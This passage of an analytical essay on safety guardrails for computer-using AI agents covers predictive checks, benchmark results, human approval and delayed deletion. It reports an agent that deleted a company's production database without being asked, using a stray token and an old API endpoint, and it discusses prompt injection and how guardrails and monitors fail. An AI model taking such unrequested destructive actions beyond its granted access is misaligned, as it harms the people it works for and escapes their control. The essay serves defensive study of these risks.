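The two kinds of check are more alike than their formulas make them look. If the world model is an LLM that reads the same screen as the reactive check, its forecast contains no new facts about the computer. Forecasting only makes the model spend more effort on consequences it might have considered anyway. A reactive guardrail with the rule "never change the system's Python version" would also catch the mistake, without predicting anything. Prediction is most useful against harms that nobody thought to write a specific rule about, provided the model knows enough to foresee them.

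### How SafePred handles one action

Chen and colleagues built SafePred, a guardrail for agents that operate a computer through clicks and keystrokes. They assume that the agent has no bad intentions and that the danger comes from its own poor decisions or from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads.

1. Before the task starts, an LLM extracts safety rules from written documents and merges duplicates. SafePred adds a general rule that every action must serve the user's task.
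2. The agent proposes candidate actions. In the main experiments it proposed only one at a time.
3. A prompted LLM acts as the world model. It reads a text version of the screen, the candidate action, the task, the safety rules, the current plan and up to seven recent steps.
4. The world model makes a short-term prediction of how the screen will change. It also makes a long-term prediction of whether the action will advance the task, create obstacles or cause something irreversible.
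5. It lists the safety rules that the action would break, and SafePred converts these into a risk score $r(a)$. An action passes if $r(a) \le \tau$, where the threshold $\tau$ is 0.7 in the published cases.
6. If no candidate passes, the world model explains the problem and suggests an alternative. The agent revises its plan for the rest of the task and then proposes a new action, which SafePred checks in the same way.

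The cycle has a maximum number of attempts, but the published algorithm doesn't specify what happens when they run out. The agent could stop, ask a person or execute the last proposal anyway.

The long-term prediction is a single statement about the future, made without a rollout. Chen and colleagues chose this design partly to avoid compounding errors and partly because an attacker can inject instructions at any point. However, the design produces no predicted intermediate states to check.

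In one case, an agent was about to run a script with administrator rights. The world model predicted that the agent would type the word "password" when the system asked for one. SafePred gave the action a risk score of 0.8, and the agent then proposed waiting for the user to enter the real password. In another case, SafePred blocked an agent that kept clicking the same bookmark button, which was harmless but broke the general rule about serving the task. SafePred therefore helps agents finish tasks as well as act safely, which matters when interpreting its results. In the published cases, every blocked action scored 0.8 and every approved correction scored 0, so the score worked more like a yes-or-no verdict than a measure of how bad the harm would be.

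### What the 97.6% measures

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on two benchmarks with an agent based on GPT-4o. WASP contains prompt injections on web pages, and OS-Harm contains desktop tasks with either prompt injections or opportunities for the agent to misbehave on its own. The strongest baseline was HarmonyGuard, a reactive guardrail that also checks actions against written rules and suggests corrections. SafePred and HarmonyGuard both used the LLM Qwen3-Max.

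| | No guardrail | General safety prompt | Safety rules in the prompt | HarmonyGuard | SafePred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WASP: followed the safety rules | 54.8% | 77.4% | 89.3% | 92.9% | 97.6% |
| WASP: completed the task | 63.1% | 54.8% | 61.9% | 76.2% | 97.6% |
| OS-Harm: followed the safety rules | 87.0% | 95.0% | 92.0% | 93.0% | 99.0% |
| OS-Harm: completed the task | 22.0% | 16.0% | 17.0% | 24.0% | 35.0% |

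The percentages for WASP imply 84 tasks, so the agent followed the rules in 82 with SafePred, 78 with HarmonyGuard, and 75 with the rules simply put in its prompt. SafePred had a larger advantage in completing tasks. The experimenters took the safety rules from the papers that introduced the benchmarks, but a company writing rules for its own agents wouldn't know in advance what would go wrong.

Chen and colleagues classify every WASP attack as a short-term risk, so the 97.6% doesn't measure protection against delayed harm. To test long-term risk, they selected 44 OS-Harm tasks in which the agent might, for example, write insecure code or make later review harder. The agent followed the safety rules in 41 of these tasks without a guardrail and in all 44 with SafePred. When they removed the long-term prediction, the number fell back to 41. With the general safety prompt, the agent also followed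 the rules in all 44 but completed only one task.

SafePred's reported success rate on these long-term tasks is 35.0%, but this repeats the figure for all 100 OS-Harm tasks. Subtracting the 24 successes on short-term tasks from the total of 35 leaves 11 successes on the 44 long-term tasks, or 25%, compared with 10 successes without a guardrail. The direct evidence that SafePred prevents delayed harm is therefore limited to three tasks, plus one more completed task. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks mostly test immediate violations.

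Chen and colleagues also trained a smaller world model, SafePred-8B, to imitate the answers of larger models. The 1,575 training and validation examples and the test tasks all came from OS-Harm. They held back a tenth of the examples for validation but don't describe a separate set of tasks for the final test, so SafePred-8B's 94.0% compliance may partly reflect familiarity with the tasks. The training seems to have added little, because every model without it in the comparison, including the one SafePred-8B started from, reached at least 92.0%.

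SafePred did much worse when a competing team tested it on other benchmarks. In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that it flagged between 14.7% and 37.5% of unsafe runs on four benchmarks. On SafetyDrift, where risks build up over several steps, it flagged 37.0% of the unsafe runs and 44.4% of the safe ones. In a live test with a GPT-5.1 agent, SafePred raised the agent's safety rate on 48 unsafe cases from 18.8% to 41.7%, but lowered its completion rate on 52 harmless cases from 94.2% to 67.3%. SafePred's performance depends on its rules and underlying LLM, which a competitor has little incentive to optimise. Even so, the results suggest a new user shouldn't expect anything close to 97.6%.

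### Advice or enforcement

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether giving forecasts more influence over an agent makes it safer, by comparing three conditions. In the first, the agent received no forecasts. In the advisory condition, it could ask a world model about an action and was free to ignore the answer. In the enforced condition, a guardrail modelled on SafePred checked each eligible action, blocked those that looked too risky and checked every revision.

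Four models served as agents, and each also acted as its own world model. The digital tasks came from HarnessAudit, a benchmark of office-style workflows with limits on tools, files and information sharing. Its safety score runs from 0 to 100 and falls as the agent breaks these limits. The completion score uses the same scale and gives partial credit for unfinished tasks.

| Agent model | Safety: no forecast | Safety: advisory | Safety: enforced | Completion: no forecast | Completion: advisory | Completion: enforced |
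|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.81 | 73.40 | 85.10 | 83.63 | 84.42 | 82.41 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.51 | 70.12 | 72.20 | 88.07 | 88.21 | 88.16 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.41 | 62.54 | 74.50 | 85.69 | 84.22 | 77.26 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.51 | 75.12 | 78.29 | 89.81 | 83.31 | 85.15 |

Enforcement raised the safety score for all four models on these tasks. GLM-5.3-Flash gained ten points in safety but lost more than eight in completion, while Gemini-3.7-Flash gained less than three points in safety and lost none in completion. Advice raised the safety score for two models and lowered it for the other two.

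The second environment was IS-Bench, a set of simulated household tasks such as cleaning an electric fan. Its strictest measure is the share of runs in which the agent completes the task and the benchmark can confirm that it did so safely. Enforcement raised this share from 20.4% to 33.0% for Gemini-3.7-Flash but lowered it for the other three models, by 0.6 percentage points for Qwen3.5-27B, 7.1 for GLM-5.3-Flash and 1.5 for GPT-5.6-Terra.

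Some of these differences are probably noise. In the advisory condition, GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted the world model during the household tasks, yet its rate of confirmed safe success was 5.5 points lower than without forecasts. That drop must have come from chance or the changed instructions. On the digital tasks, Qwen3.5-27B's safety score without forecasts ranged from 76.8 to 78.8 across three sets of experiments. GLM-5.3-Flash's ten-point gain is much larger than that two-point spread, but Gemini-3.7-Flash's 2.7-point gain is not.

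The world model's advice often changed what the agents did without making it safer. On digital tasks, the agents changed their proposed action about nine times out of ten after consulting it. The recorded rate of correction from unsafe to safe was between 0 and 20%, depending on the model. Agents misuse simulators in similar ways on ordinary tasks.

Enforcement also raised average token use per digital task from about 135,000 to 850,000, a factor of 6.3, because each check repeated the history and the safety rules and each blocked action led to another proposal. On household tasks, token use rose by a factor of 3.2. In SafePred's own experiments on OS-Harm, it rose by a factor of 1.9, while average latency tripled.

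SafePred's agent completed more tasks with the guardrail, while most of the agents in the later study completed fewer. The agents' abilities may explain the difference. GPT-4o completed only 22% of OS-Harm tasks without the guardrail, so suggestions about how to proceed could help it a lot. The newer agents already scored between 84 and 90 for completion on digital tasks, so they had less to gain from suggestions, and a guardrail was more likely to interrupt useful work.

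### Why accuracy can hide missed harm

This kind of guardrail can block a harmful action only if it predicts the harm. The example below compares three hypothetical predictors on an agent's 1,000 proposed actions, 50 of which are harmful.

| Predictor | Harmful actions caught | False alarms | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls everything safe | 0 of 50 | 0 | 95.0% | 0% |
| Rarely raises an alarm | 20 of 50 | 10 | 96.0% | 40% |
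| Often raises an alarm | 45 of 50 | 100 | 89.5% | 90% |

Accuracy is the share of all actions that the predictor labels correctly, while recall is the share of harmful actions that it catches. The least accurate predictor in the table catches the largest share of the harmful actions. Whether it is the best guardrail depends on how much is lost to its 100 false alarms, as in the earlier break-even rule.

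Zhao and colleagues gave seven models the beginning of a recorded run and the agent's next action, then asked whether that action or a specific later one would break a safety rule. Several models were fairly accurate overall but missed many violations. Others were less accurate but had steadier recall, the share of actual violations a model catches. On the digital tasks, Alibaba's trained world model, Qwen-AgentWorld, kept comparatively stable recall when it judged later actions directly. Giving a model a task's full safety rules could also improve recall without producing the highest accuracy.

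Chen and colleagues report that SafePred labelled individual WASP steps with 90.6% accuracy, slightly above the 89.5% of HarmonyGuard, and wrongly flagged 4.5% of the safe steps. These numbers don't tell us the recall. If $u$ is the share of steps that are unsafe and $q$ is the recall, then

$$0.906 = uq + (1-u)(1-0.045).$$

If 20% of steps were unsafe, recall would be 71%. If 10% were unsafe, the same accuracy would mean a recall of 47%, and the guardrail would miss more than half of the unsafe steps.

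### A long-range test that also asks what the agent will do

Zhao and colleagues found that recall dropped after the first action in several of the models they tested, and they conclude that world models are unreliable over longer horizons. However, they did not test whether the models could predict the long-term consequences of an action.

In the paper's example of the task, an agent inspects an internal report, drafts a public summary, publishes a version containing private identifiers and then acknowledges that the operation has finished. The correct labels for the four actions are safe, safe, unsafe and safe. To label the third action correctly when the agent opens the report, a model has to guess that the agent will later publish something and forget to remove the identifiers. Opening the report doesn't make this inevitable. A model that expected a careful agent would predict four safe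 actions, and the test would count a missed violation even if the model understood exactly what publishing identifiers would do.

The Python example is almost the reverse, because the first action causes the damage whatever the agent does next. When the package manager later fails, the command that reveals the failure may not break any rule, so a test that labels each later action separately could miss the failure's connection to the first action.

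Some harm depends on the agent's later choices. Lin and colleagues give the example of an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link to that folder. To intervene at the first step, a guardrail has to predict the agent's behavior as well as its environment. But unlike with the Python change, the guardrail can also wait until the agent tries to create the link, as long as it has a record of where the file came from.

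The drop in recall is thus good evidence that models struggle to forecast how a whole run will continue, but weaker evidence that they cannot foresee the delayed effects of the action they are judging. A better test of whether they can foresee those effects would execute the action in a copy of the environment, continue with several plausible sequences of later actions and measure how often harm followed. Comparing these runs with others that skipped the action would show whether the action caused the harm.

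### What happened when the forecasts were altered

Zhao and colleagues tested whether agents use the content of forecasts by altering the forecasts in the enforced condition. They deleted the explanation, replaced it with unrelated text, replaced it with filler of about the same length, or garbled its key words. In a fifth version, they inverted the whole forecast, so that risky actions appeared safe and safe ones risky. In a sixth, they replaced the forecast with the result of executing the action in a sandbox, a separate copy of the environment.

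Unrelated text raised Qwen3.5-27B's safety score from 85.1 to 88.6. Zhao and colleagues take results like this to mean that safety gains don't require the agent to use a valid forecast. But all four versions that changed only the text kept the forecast's original verdict on whether the action was risky. The guardrail could still have correctly blocked actions based on that verdict, even though the agent no longer received a useful explanation.

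The explanation did seem to help the agent finish its work. Qwen3.5-27B's completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9 when unrelated text replaced the explanation, which suggests that the agent used at least some of the content. The score presumably fell because an agent that doesn't know why its action was blocked has trouble finding an acceptable alternative. Results varied by model, though. Removing, replacing or garbling the explanation made GLM-5.3-Flash safer but less productive, and lowered both scores for Gemini-3.7-Flash.

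Only the inversion reversed the verdict. The table gives safety and completion scores on the digital tasks.

| Forecast | Qwen3.5-27B | GLM-5.3-Flash | Gemini-3.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 / 83.6 | 64.4 / 85.7 | 69.5 / 88.1 |
| Unaltered | 85.1 / 82.4 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| Inverted | 90.1 / 13.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 | 100.0 / 4.7 |
| Replaced by sandbox result | 84.7 / 78.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

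With inverted forecasts, Gemini-3.7-Flash received a perfect safety score while doing almost nothing. Inverting the forecasts makes the guardrail block safe actions, which are most of what an agent does. An agent blocked at its first harmless step never reaches the harmful one, so it commits no violations and the safety score subtracts no penalties.

Evaluations should therefore report task completion alongside safety, or use a measure that requires both in the same run. IS-Bench does the latter by counting confirmed safe successes, and SafePred does it by counting tasks that the agent completes within the rules. On OS-Harm, the agent completed 34% of tasks within the rules with SafePred and 22% without a guardrail. These figures are lower than the safety scores of 99% and 87%, but they are harder for an agent to raise by doing nothing.

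### Verified forecasts and later violations

Sandbox results should be the best forecasts available, because the real software produces them. They raised Gemini-3.7-Flash's safety score by ten points over ordinary forecasts without lowering completion. Qwen3.5-27B and GLM-5.3-Flash were about as safe as they were with ordinary forecasts. All three models still committed violations with sandbox results.

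Zhao and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to the agents' later decisions, which didn't preserve the safety of the action that the sandbox had verified. This is plausible for harm that builds up over several steps. But in the enforced condition, the guardrail also checks eligible later actions. Some violations may have come from unchecked actions, or may have broken rules that the final evaluation covered but the sandbox checks didn't. The scores alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

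In one run, an agent preparing a compliance report consulted the world model because the filing would be irreversible. The forecast showed no violations, and the agent treated this as approval and submitted the report. The evaluation then recorded a breach of an access rule.

In another run, an agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the action and recommended switching off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulated strip had no switch it could use. The agent then proposed pouring again. This time the world model identified the same danger but gave the action a risk score of 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, partly because pouring was central to the task. The guardrail allowed the action, and the agent failed both the safety check and the task.

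Each time an agent proposes the same harmful action, the guardrail has another chance to approve it by mistake, much as a planner with many harmful options is likely to find one that looks safe. A guardrail could record the actions it has blocked and keep blocking them until something relevant changes in the environment, which had not happened in the kettle example.

### Training a guardrail to recognise where a run is heading

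Other teams have built guardrails to try to avoid the drawbacks of prompting a general LLM to write a forecast before every action. The later study by Zhao and colleagues cites these guardrails but tests none of them, so its results don't show how well they work.

DreamGuard, which Lin and colleagues proposed as an alternative to SafePred, estimates risk without writing a forecast. A small language model turns each observation and action into a list of numbers. A recurrent network, which updates a fixed-size memory at every step, then predicts a numerical representation of the next state. From this it estimates the risk that the proposed action is itself hazardous and the risk that the run is heading towards a hazard.

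To teach the second estimate, the developers labelled the steps before a hazard as partly risky. A step $d$ steps before the hazard, up to a maximum of three, received the label

$$y = e^{-(d-1)/1.5}.$$

The last step before the hazard therefore counts as 1, the step before it as 0.51, and the step before that as 0.26. At run time, DreamGuard combines recent estimates so that several weak warnings can add up. It blocks an action if the immediate risk is high and puts it on hold if the combined risk is high.

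DreamGuard takes about 25 milliseconds per check, compared with 7 to 19 seconds for SafePred in the same experiments. On the SafetyDrift benchmark, it flagged 96.3% of unsafe runs and had a false-alarm rate of 3.7%, but it had trained on other runs from that benchmark. On the three benchmarks it hadn't trained on, it flagged 74 to 77% of unsafe runs, with false-alarm rates of 9.8% to 29.4%. On one of these three, judging the predicted next state instead of the current one cut the false-alarm rate from 25.4% to 9.8% and hardly changed recall. In the live test, DreamGuard reached a safety rate of 72.9% and let the agent complete 90.4% of the harmless cases. TS-Guard, which Lin and colleagues class as reactive, reached 66.7% with the same completion rate, a difference of three unsafe cases.

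DreamGuard is fast enough to check every action in practice. However, it produces only scores, so neither the agent nor a person can tell what harm it predicts. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that it also doesn't suggest safer actions.

*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the written forecast and trains a model to make it useful. In its example of delayed harm, which resembles the Python case, an agent sets up graphics software that needs an older driver. It later plans to install a newer driver for another task, which would break the first setup. The paper's guardrail, Vanguard, first writes a short summary of what the agent is likely to do next and what will result. It then uses this summary and the history to label the run safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe.

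During training, a summary $S$ earned the reward

$$r = (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{Sim}(S, s) + \lambda u,$$

where $\mathrm{Sim}(S, s)$ measures how well it matches a summary $s$ of what really happened, and $u$ is the average reward for the safety judgements that the model made after reading it. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a forecast had to be both accurate and useful for the decision. Xiong and colleagues then measured what the forecast contributed. The table gives the average success rate of attacks or unsafe plans on three benchmarks, along with the share of harmless tasks that the agent completed on one of them.

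| Guardrail | Attacks or unsafe plans that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2% | 68.0% |
| Trained without forecasting | 14.9% | 52.6% |
| Trained with forecasting, forecast removed in use | 12.3% | 55.7% |
| Full Vanguard | 7.2% | 68.0% |
| Given a summary of the true future | 5.2% | 68.0% |

A guardrail trained without forecasting already prevented most of the harm. Adding forecasting halved the remaining harm and avoided the drop in completed tasks. Because this compares guardrails trained with and without forecasting, it is better evidence that forecast content can matter than the experiments with prompted models. However, each version was trained only once, so part of the difference could be chance. Removing the forecast from a model trained with one may also have worsened its performance for reasons unrelated to the lost information.

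Vanguard worked less well when it had to judge early. When it could see only the first quarter of a run, 28.0% of the attacks or unsafe plans succeeded on average. On LPS-Bench, which concentrates on planning mistakes with delayed consequences, 49.8% succeeded, compared with 7.5% when Vanguard could see the whole run up to each decision. Foresight thus helped most when the agent was already close to the harmful step. That is early enough to stop a known dangerous action, but it may be too late if an earlier step has already done the damage.

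*SafeMCP* (Zhao et al., 2026) describes a system that looks ahead and filters the tools available to an agent, and also intervenes when necessary. If the system removes a tool for deleting files, the agent can't use it to delete the logs, even if a later forecast wrongly classifies the deletion as safe. But the system filters tools before the agent's exact needs are clear, so it can also remove one that the task requires.

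Vanguard blocks an action only when it labels the run unsafe. It lets potentially unsafe runs continue, although some may contain the uncertain, delayed harm that predictive guardrails are meant to catch. Blocking all of these runs would interrupt more harmless work, so they are good candidates for human confirmation.

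## Human approval, staged execution and undo

Asking a person to confirm an uncertain action helps only if they can tell what it will do. If they misjudge it or nobody asks them, the outcome depends on whether someone can reverse the damage. Both problems arose in April 2026, when a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms.

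### The PocketOS deletion

The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the day after the deletion. PocketOS used the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 and rented servers and storage from the cloud provider Railway. Crane describes the following sequence.

1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test version of the system. Customers use a separate live version, called production.
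2. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix this by deleting a volume, which is a unit of storage on Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. Deleting a volume requires an API token, a kind of password for programs. The agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane's company had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. The agent sent Railway a single `volumeDelete` request containing the volume's ID. Railway's API executed it without asking for confirmation.
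5. The volume held the production database. The database and its backups disappeared from PocketOS's account, and the newest copy Crane could still restore was three months old.

The deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

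### Were the data and the backups really gone?

Crane and Railway both say that the deleted data was recovered, so there is little reason to doubt it. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes a 27 April post in which Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Only Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, states outright that the customer has all its data back. Crane's earlier post, written when he still believed that three months of data were lost, is out of date, as is Techzine's report that recent data could not be fully recovered.

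Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, an ABC News report, relays that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive, Jake Cooper, contacting Crane. By then, however, PocketOS had been without it for about two days. Leib's report implies that the deletion happened on Saturday 25 April, but Crane's timeline and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* both put it on Friday 24 April.

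Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and Crane concluded from this that Railway stored the backups inside the volume they were meant to protect. Abdelwahab said that the request triggered a cascading deletion that made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also kept separate "disaster backups" offsite. These accounts leave it unclear where the ordinary backups physically were. Either way, one request put the data and every recent backup beyond the customer's reach, and recovery depended on copies the customer couldn't see or restore.

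Another customer had made the same request 11 days earlier. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) describes deleting the wrong one of two volumes through the API and asking Railway for any surviving copy. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and the public thread ends without a recovery. The post doesn't mention an AI agent. The missing safeguard was therefore a danger to people and ordinary scripts too, and customers could not count on the offsite copies.

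The two sides also disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be restricted. Crane writes that no token could be limited by operation, environment or resource, so every token had full power. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to a workspace or a project, and says project tokens could be further restricted to one environment. PocketOS's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's design did not make it obvious which kind to choose. It seems PocketOS could have used a staging-only token, which should have prevented a deletion in production. But Abdelwahab describes no ordinary token that could only manage domains, so Crane's complaint about operations still appears to hold.

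### The agent's explanation is not evidence of the cause

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane presents this answer as a confession, and news reports repeated it.

When the agent answered, its context contained the command, the safety rules and a question about what had gone wrong. Given that context, it was likely to apologize and list the rules the command had broken, regardless of how it had come to issue the command. The Gemini CLI agent also gave a confident account of its own failure, and part of that account was false.

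Crane confirms that nobody had requested a deletion and that the rules the agent quoted resemble Cursor's instructions and his own. But the agent's claim that it guessed concerns why it acted, and the text and tool calls it produced before the deletion would be better evidence of that than its explanation. For example, they could show whether it looked up which environment the volume belonged to. Crane's post includes the final command but not the text and tool calls that preceded it.

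The practical lessons are the same whatever the agent's reasons were. The agent could read a token with access to production, and Railway's API would immediately delete a volume for anyone who held that token.

### What a person sees, and what can still change

A person could have intervened at four points. The prompts in the last column of the table are reconstructions, since nobody has published any from the PocketOS run.

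| Point of intervention | What the person sees | What can change after approval | What PocketOS would probably have seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving the plan | Intended steps, in words | The agent meets an error and adds steps | A routine staging task with no deletion |
| Approving each action | The exact command | The contents of the target; side effects may also be missing from the command | A request to delete a volume, identified by a code |
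| Confirming only irreversible actions | A few selected commands | The same as above | The same request, if the selection rule covered it |
| Reviewing afterwards | The actual result | The action is over, but the time left to undo it may run out | A missing database |

Of the forms of approval, approving a plan shows the person the most of the task, but in the least detail. The agent deleted the volume in response to an error that arose during the work, so the deletion might not have appeared in any plan. Plan approval would help here only if the software stopped the agent from taking steps outside the approved plan. Cursor's Plan Mode is supposed to keep the agent from changing anything until the user agrees. In *What are best practices for backing up the production data?*, a Railway customer, document8n, repeats a claim that the agent was in this mode when it deleted the volume. Crane's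 long account doesn't mention this, and nobody has confirmed it.

A prompt to approve each action shows the person what will run, but not necessarily what it will do. The PocketOS command identified the volume by a string beginning "3d2c42fb", which doesn't reveal that the volume held production data. A tired developer who thought the agent was working in staging could easily have approved it. A better prompt would give the volume's name and environment, the service using it, and the backups that would be deleted with it. The software would have to get these facts from Railway, because a description written by the agent could repeat the agent's mistake.

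Asking for confirmation only before irreversible actions produces fewer prompts, but somebody first has to decide which actions are irreversible, and an action's name isn't enough to tell. In April, Railway users had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made in the dashboard, while the same deletion made through the API took effect immediately. The database company Prisma instructs agents to get explicit human confirmation before resetting a database, dropping a schema or deleting data, except in a throwaway database that the agent created for the current task. This exception avoids pointless prompts during testing, provided the agent identifies the database correctly.

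A general request shouldn't count as approval for every action the agent thinks is needed to fulfill it. Anthropic describes an internal incident in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent deleted branches on the remote server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

A person who reviews an action afterwards has the best information, because they can see what happened. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion and knew exactly what was wrong, but he had no way to undo it himself.

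### How people use their chance to intervene

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested approval and correction with 248 people. The participants worked with a plan-then-execute LLM agent in a simulation, on six everyday tasks of varying risk, including flight bookings and credit card payments. The experimenters varied whether users took part in the planning and the execution.

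User involvement helped to repair imperfect plans and execution errors, which could improve the results, but in some tasks it made the plans worse. It also demanded more mental effort and made users less confident in their decisions. Involvement didn't calibrate users' trust, which would mean high trust when the agent is right and low trust when it is wrong. He and colleagues suggest that plausible plans led people to trust the agent when it was wrong.

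This weakens the case for treating an approved plan as safe. It also suggests that people need the chance to correct the agent during the run, even after approving a good plan. The tasks were simulated, so the study doesn't show how carefully people check when their own money or data is at risk.

*Magentic-UI* (2025), an open-source research prototype from Microsoft, lets users write the plan with the agent, share the work during the run and supervise several tasks at once. Its "action guards" ask for approval before sensitive steps. The evaluation used standard benchmarks, simulated users, real users and targeted safety tests. Simulated users can show whether timely help gets more tasks done, but not whether a person supervising three agents still reads approval requests after dozens of them.

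Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and its public API. Resilient Cyber's account of the figures says that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and that by 750 sessions the share exceeded 40%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to replace approval of each step with watching and stepping in, which can work when an agent spends an hour going in the wrong direction but would be little use when a single request does the damage.

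Resilient Cyber also relays an approval rate of 93%, but that rate alone isn't enough to tell whether people approve without looking. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful and 60 are harmless but unwanted. A perfect reviewer rejects those 70 and approves 93%. A reviewer who rejects 70 requests at random also approves 93%, but lets through about nine of the ten harmful ones. To distinguish them, researchers would need to know which requests were rejected, or plant some harmful requests and count how many the reviewers reject.

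Irreversible actions appear to be rare. Darwin AI, a software vendor, reports Anthropic's estimates that 0.8% of actions taken through Anthropic's API were irreversible, 80% came from agents with some kind of safeguard, and 73% appeared to involve a human in some way. The human did not necessarily approve the action.

If the 0.8% figure is roughly right, confirming only irreversible actions would save reviewers a lot of time. Reviewing 1,000 actions at five seconds each takes 83 minutes. A reviewer who sees only the eight irreversible ones can spend two minutes on each, enough time to look up what a volume contains, and finish in 16 minutes. The risk is that the software will classify an irreversible action as reversible, and the reviewer will never see it.

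Cursor now uses a classifier to reduce the number of prompts further. Cursor reports that the classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that only about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user. The classifier explains each block to the agent, which can often find a safer alternative. These figures measure convenience rather than how many harmful actions the classifier allowed.

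### Approvals that an agent can't give itself

Crane wants destructive requests to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as a text message to the owner. Several commenters on Hacker News objected that adding "Are you sure?" to an API would achieve nothing, because the agent would confirm with a second request. One called the problem a matter of privileges, not execution.

Another commenter described a more useful two-step API. The first request changes nothing and returns a random token and a list of the resources that would change. The second request must include that token, which approves only the listed changes. If the resources change in between, the approval no longer applies. This prevents an approval from covering changes the person didn't see, but an agent could still make both requests itself.

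Separate permissions would answer that objection. The combined design would work as follows.

1. The agent's credential lets it propose a deletion but not carry it out.
2. The service works out everything the deletion would remove, including linked backups, and records the current version of each item.
3. The owner receives this list through a channel that the agent can't access.
4. The owner approves with a separate credential.
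5. The service checks that nothing on the list has changed, then carries out the deletion. If something has changed, it asks again.

Railway already had part of this. Its dashboard collects proposed changes to a project and displays them as a diff, a list of differences from the current setup. Nothing takes effect until someone deploys the changes, and the user can discard any of them first. Abdelwahab writes that the company's built-in Railway Agent stages every destructive operation for review in this way. But a staged commit works only if the agent has no other way to get the same result, and the PocketOS agent bypassed Railway's protections by calling an old API endpoint directly.

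Requiring human approval makes automated jobs wait for a person. One Hacker News commenter pointed out that if every destructive request needs a human, there is little reason to offer such requests through an API. A company that creates and deletes hundreds of test databases a day would need exemptions, and a volume wrongly listed as a test could then be deleted without approval.

### Narrow permissions

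Restricting a credential, like removing a tool, protects a system even when forecasts of harm are wrong. But an agent's permissions include those of every credential it can find. PocketOS gave its agent a task in staging, but a file the agent could read held a token for the entire account. Restricting the tools listed in the agent's instructions would not have removed that token. Operators can prevent this by keeping such tokens off any machine where the agent can read files, or by running the agent in an isolated environment that doesn't contain them.

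Abdelwahab recommends Railway's remote MCP server, which connects AI tools to Railway through a fixed set of operations. Users log in through a browser and choose which projects the tool can access. The resulting tokens are short-lived and aren't stored on disk. An agent can still misuse an operation it has permission to use, and an agent with a shell can look for other credentials, so Abdelwahab's claim that the fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong.

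Some cloud services also offer deletion protection. When the owner of a database turns it on, the service refuses to delete the database until someone turns the protection off with a separate request. This stops scripts from deleting the wrong database by accident. An agent could turn the protection off to finish its task, unless its credential lacks permission to do so.

### Delayed deletion

Delayed deletion, or soft deletion, gives people time to notice a mistake. In Abdelwahab's simplified example of Railway's method, a program marks the volume and schedules the real deletion for later. Railway emails the owner a link to restore it. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), published a week after the PocketOS deletion, announced that volume deletions through the API now have the same 48-hour delay as those in the dashboard. Abdelwahab says Railway also delays the deletion of the backups.

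The right delay depends on how long people take to notice. If the time to notice averages $m$ hours and follows an exponential distribution, the chance that someone notices within a window of $w$ hours is

$$1 - e^{-w/m}.$$

With a 48-hour window, this gives 86% if people take a day to notice on average, and 25% if they take a week. People would quickly notice a missing booking database. But in the full-server case, the security team asks for the deleted logs two days later, just as a 48-hour window would be closing.

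Delayed deletion on that server would also free no space if the files stayed on the same disk. The agent would still see 480 GB in use and might empty the holding area. To prevent this, the software would have to move the files elsewhere or stop the agent from deleting them permanently. A delay is unwelcome, too, when someone has a good reason to want data deleted immediately, such as a privacy request.

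The delay confused at least one Railway customer. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a user named meirelon saw deleted volumes still listed, took this as proof that the deletions had failed, and kept repeating them. An agent that checks the results of its actions could make the same mistake. The service should label such a volume as awaiting deletion, so that the check returns the right answer.

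The protection may also cover fewer actions than its name suggests. In *Production Data Loss*, muckenhammer-create (2026) reported accidentally replacing a database volume. According to the reply, the 48-hour window applies when a user deletes a volume. It apparently doesn't apply when a user wipes one, although wiping also removes the data. Developers therefore need to list every operation that can destroy data, including overwriting, and protect each one.

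### Snapshots and compensating actions

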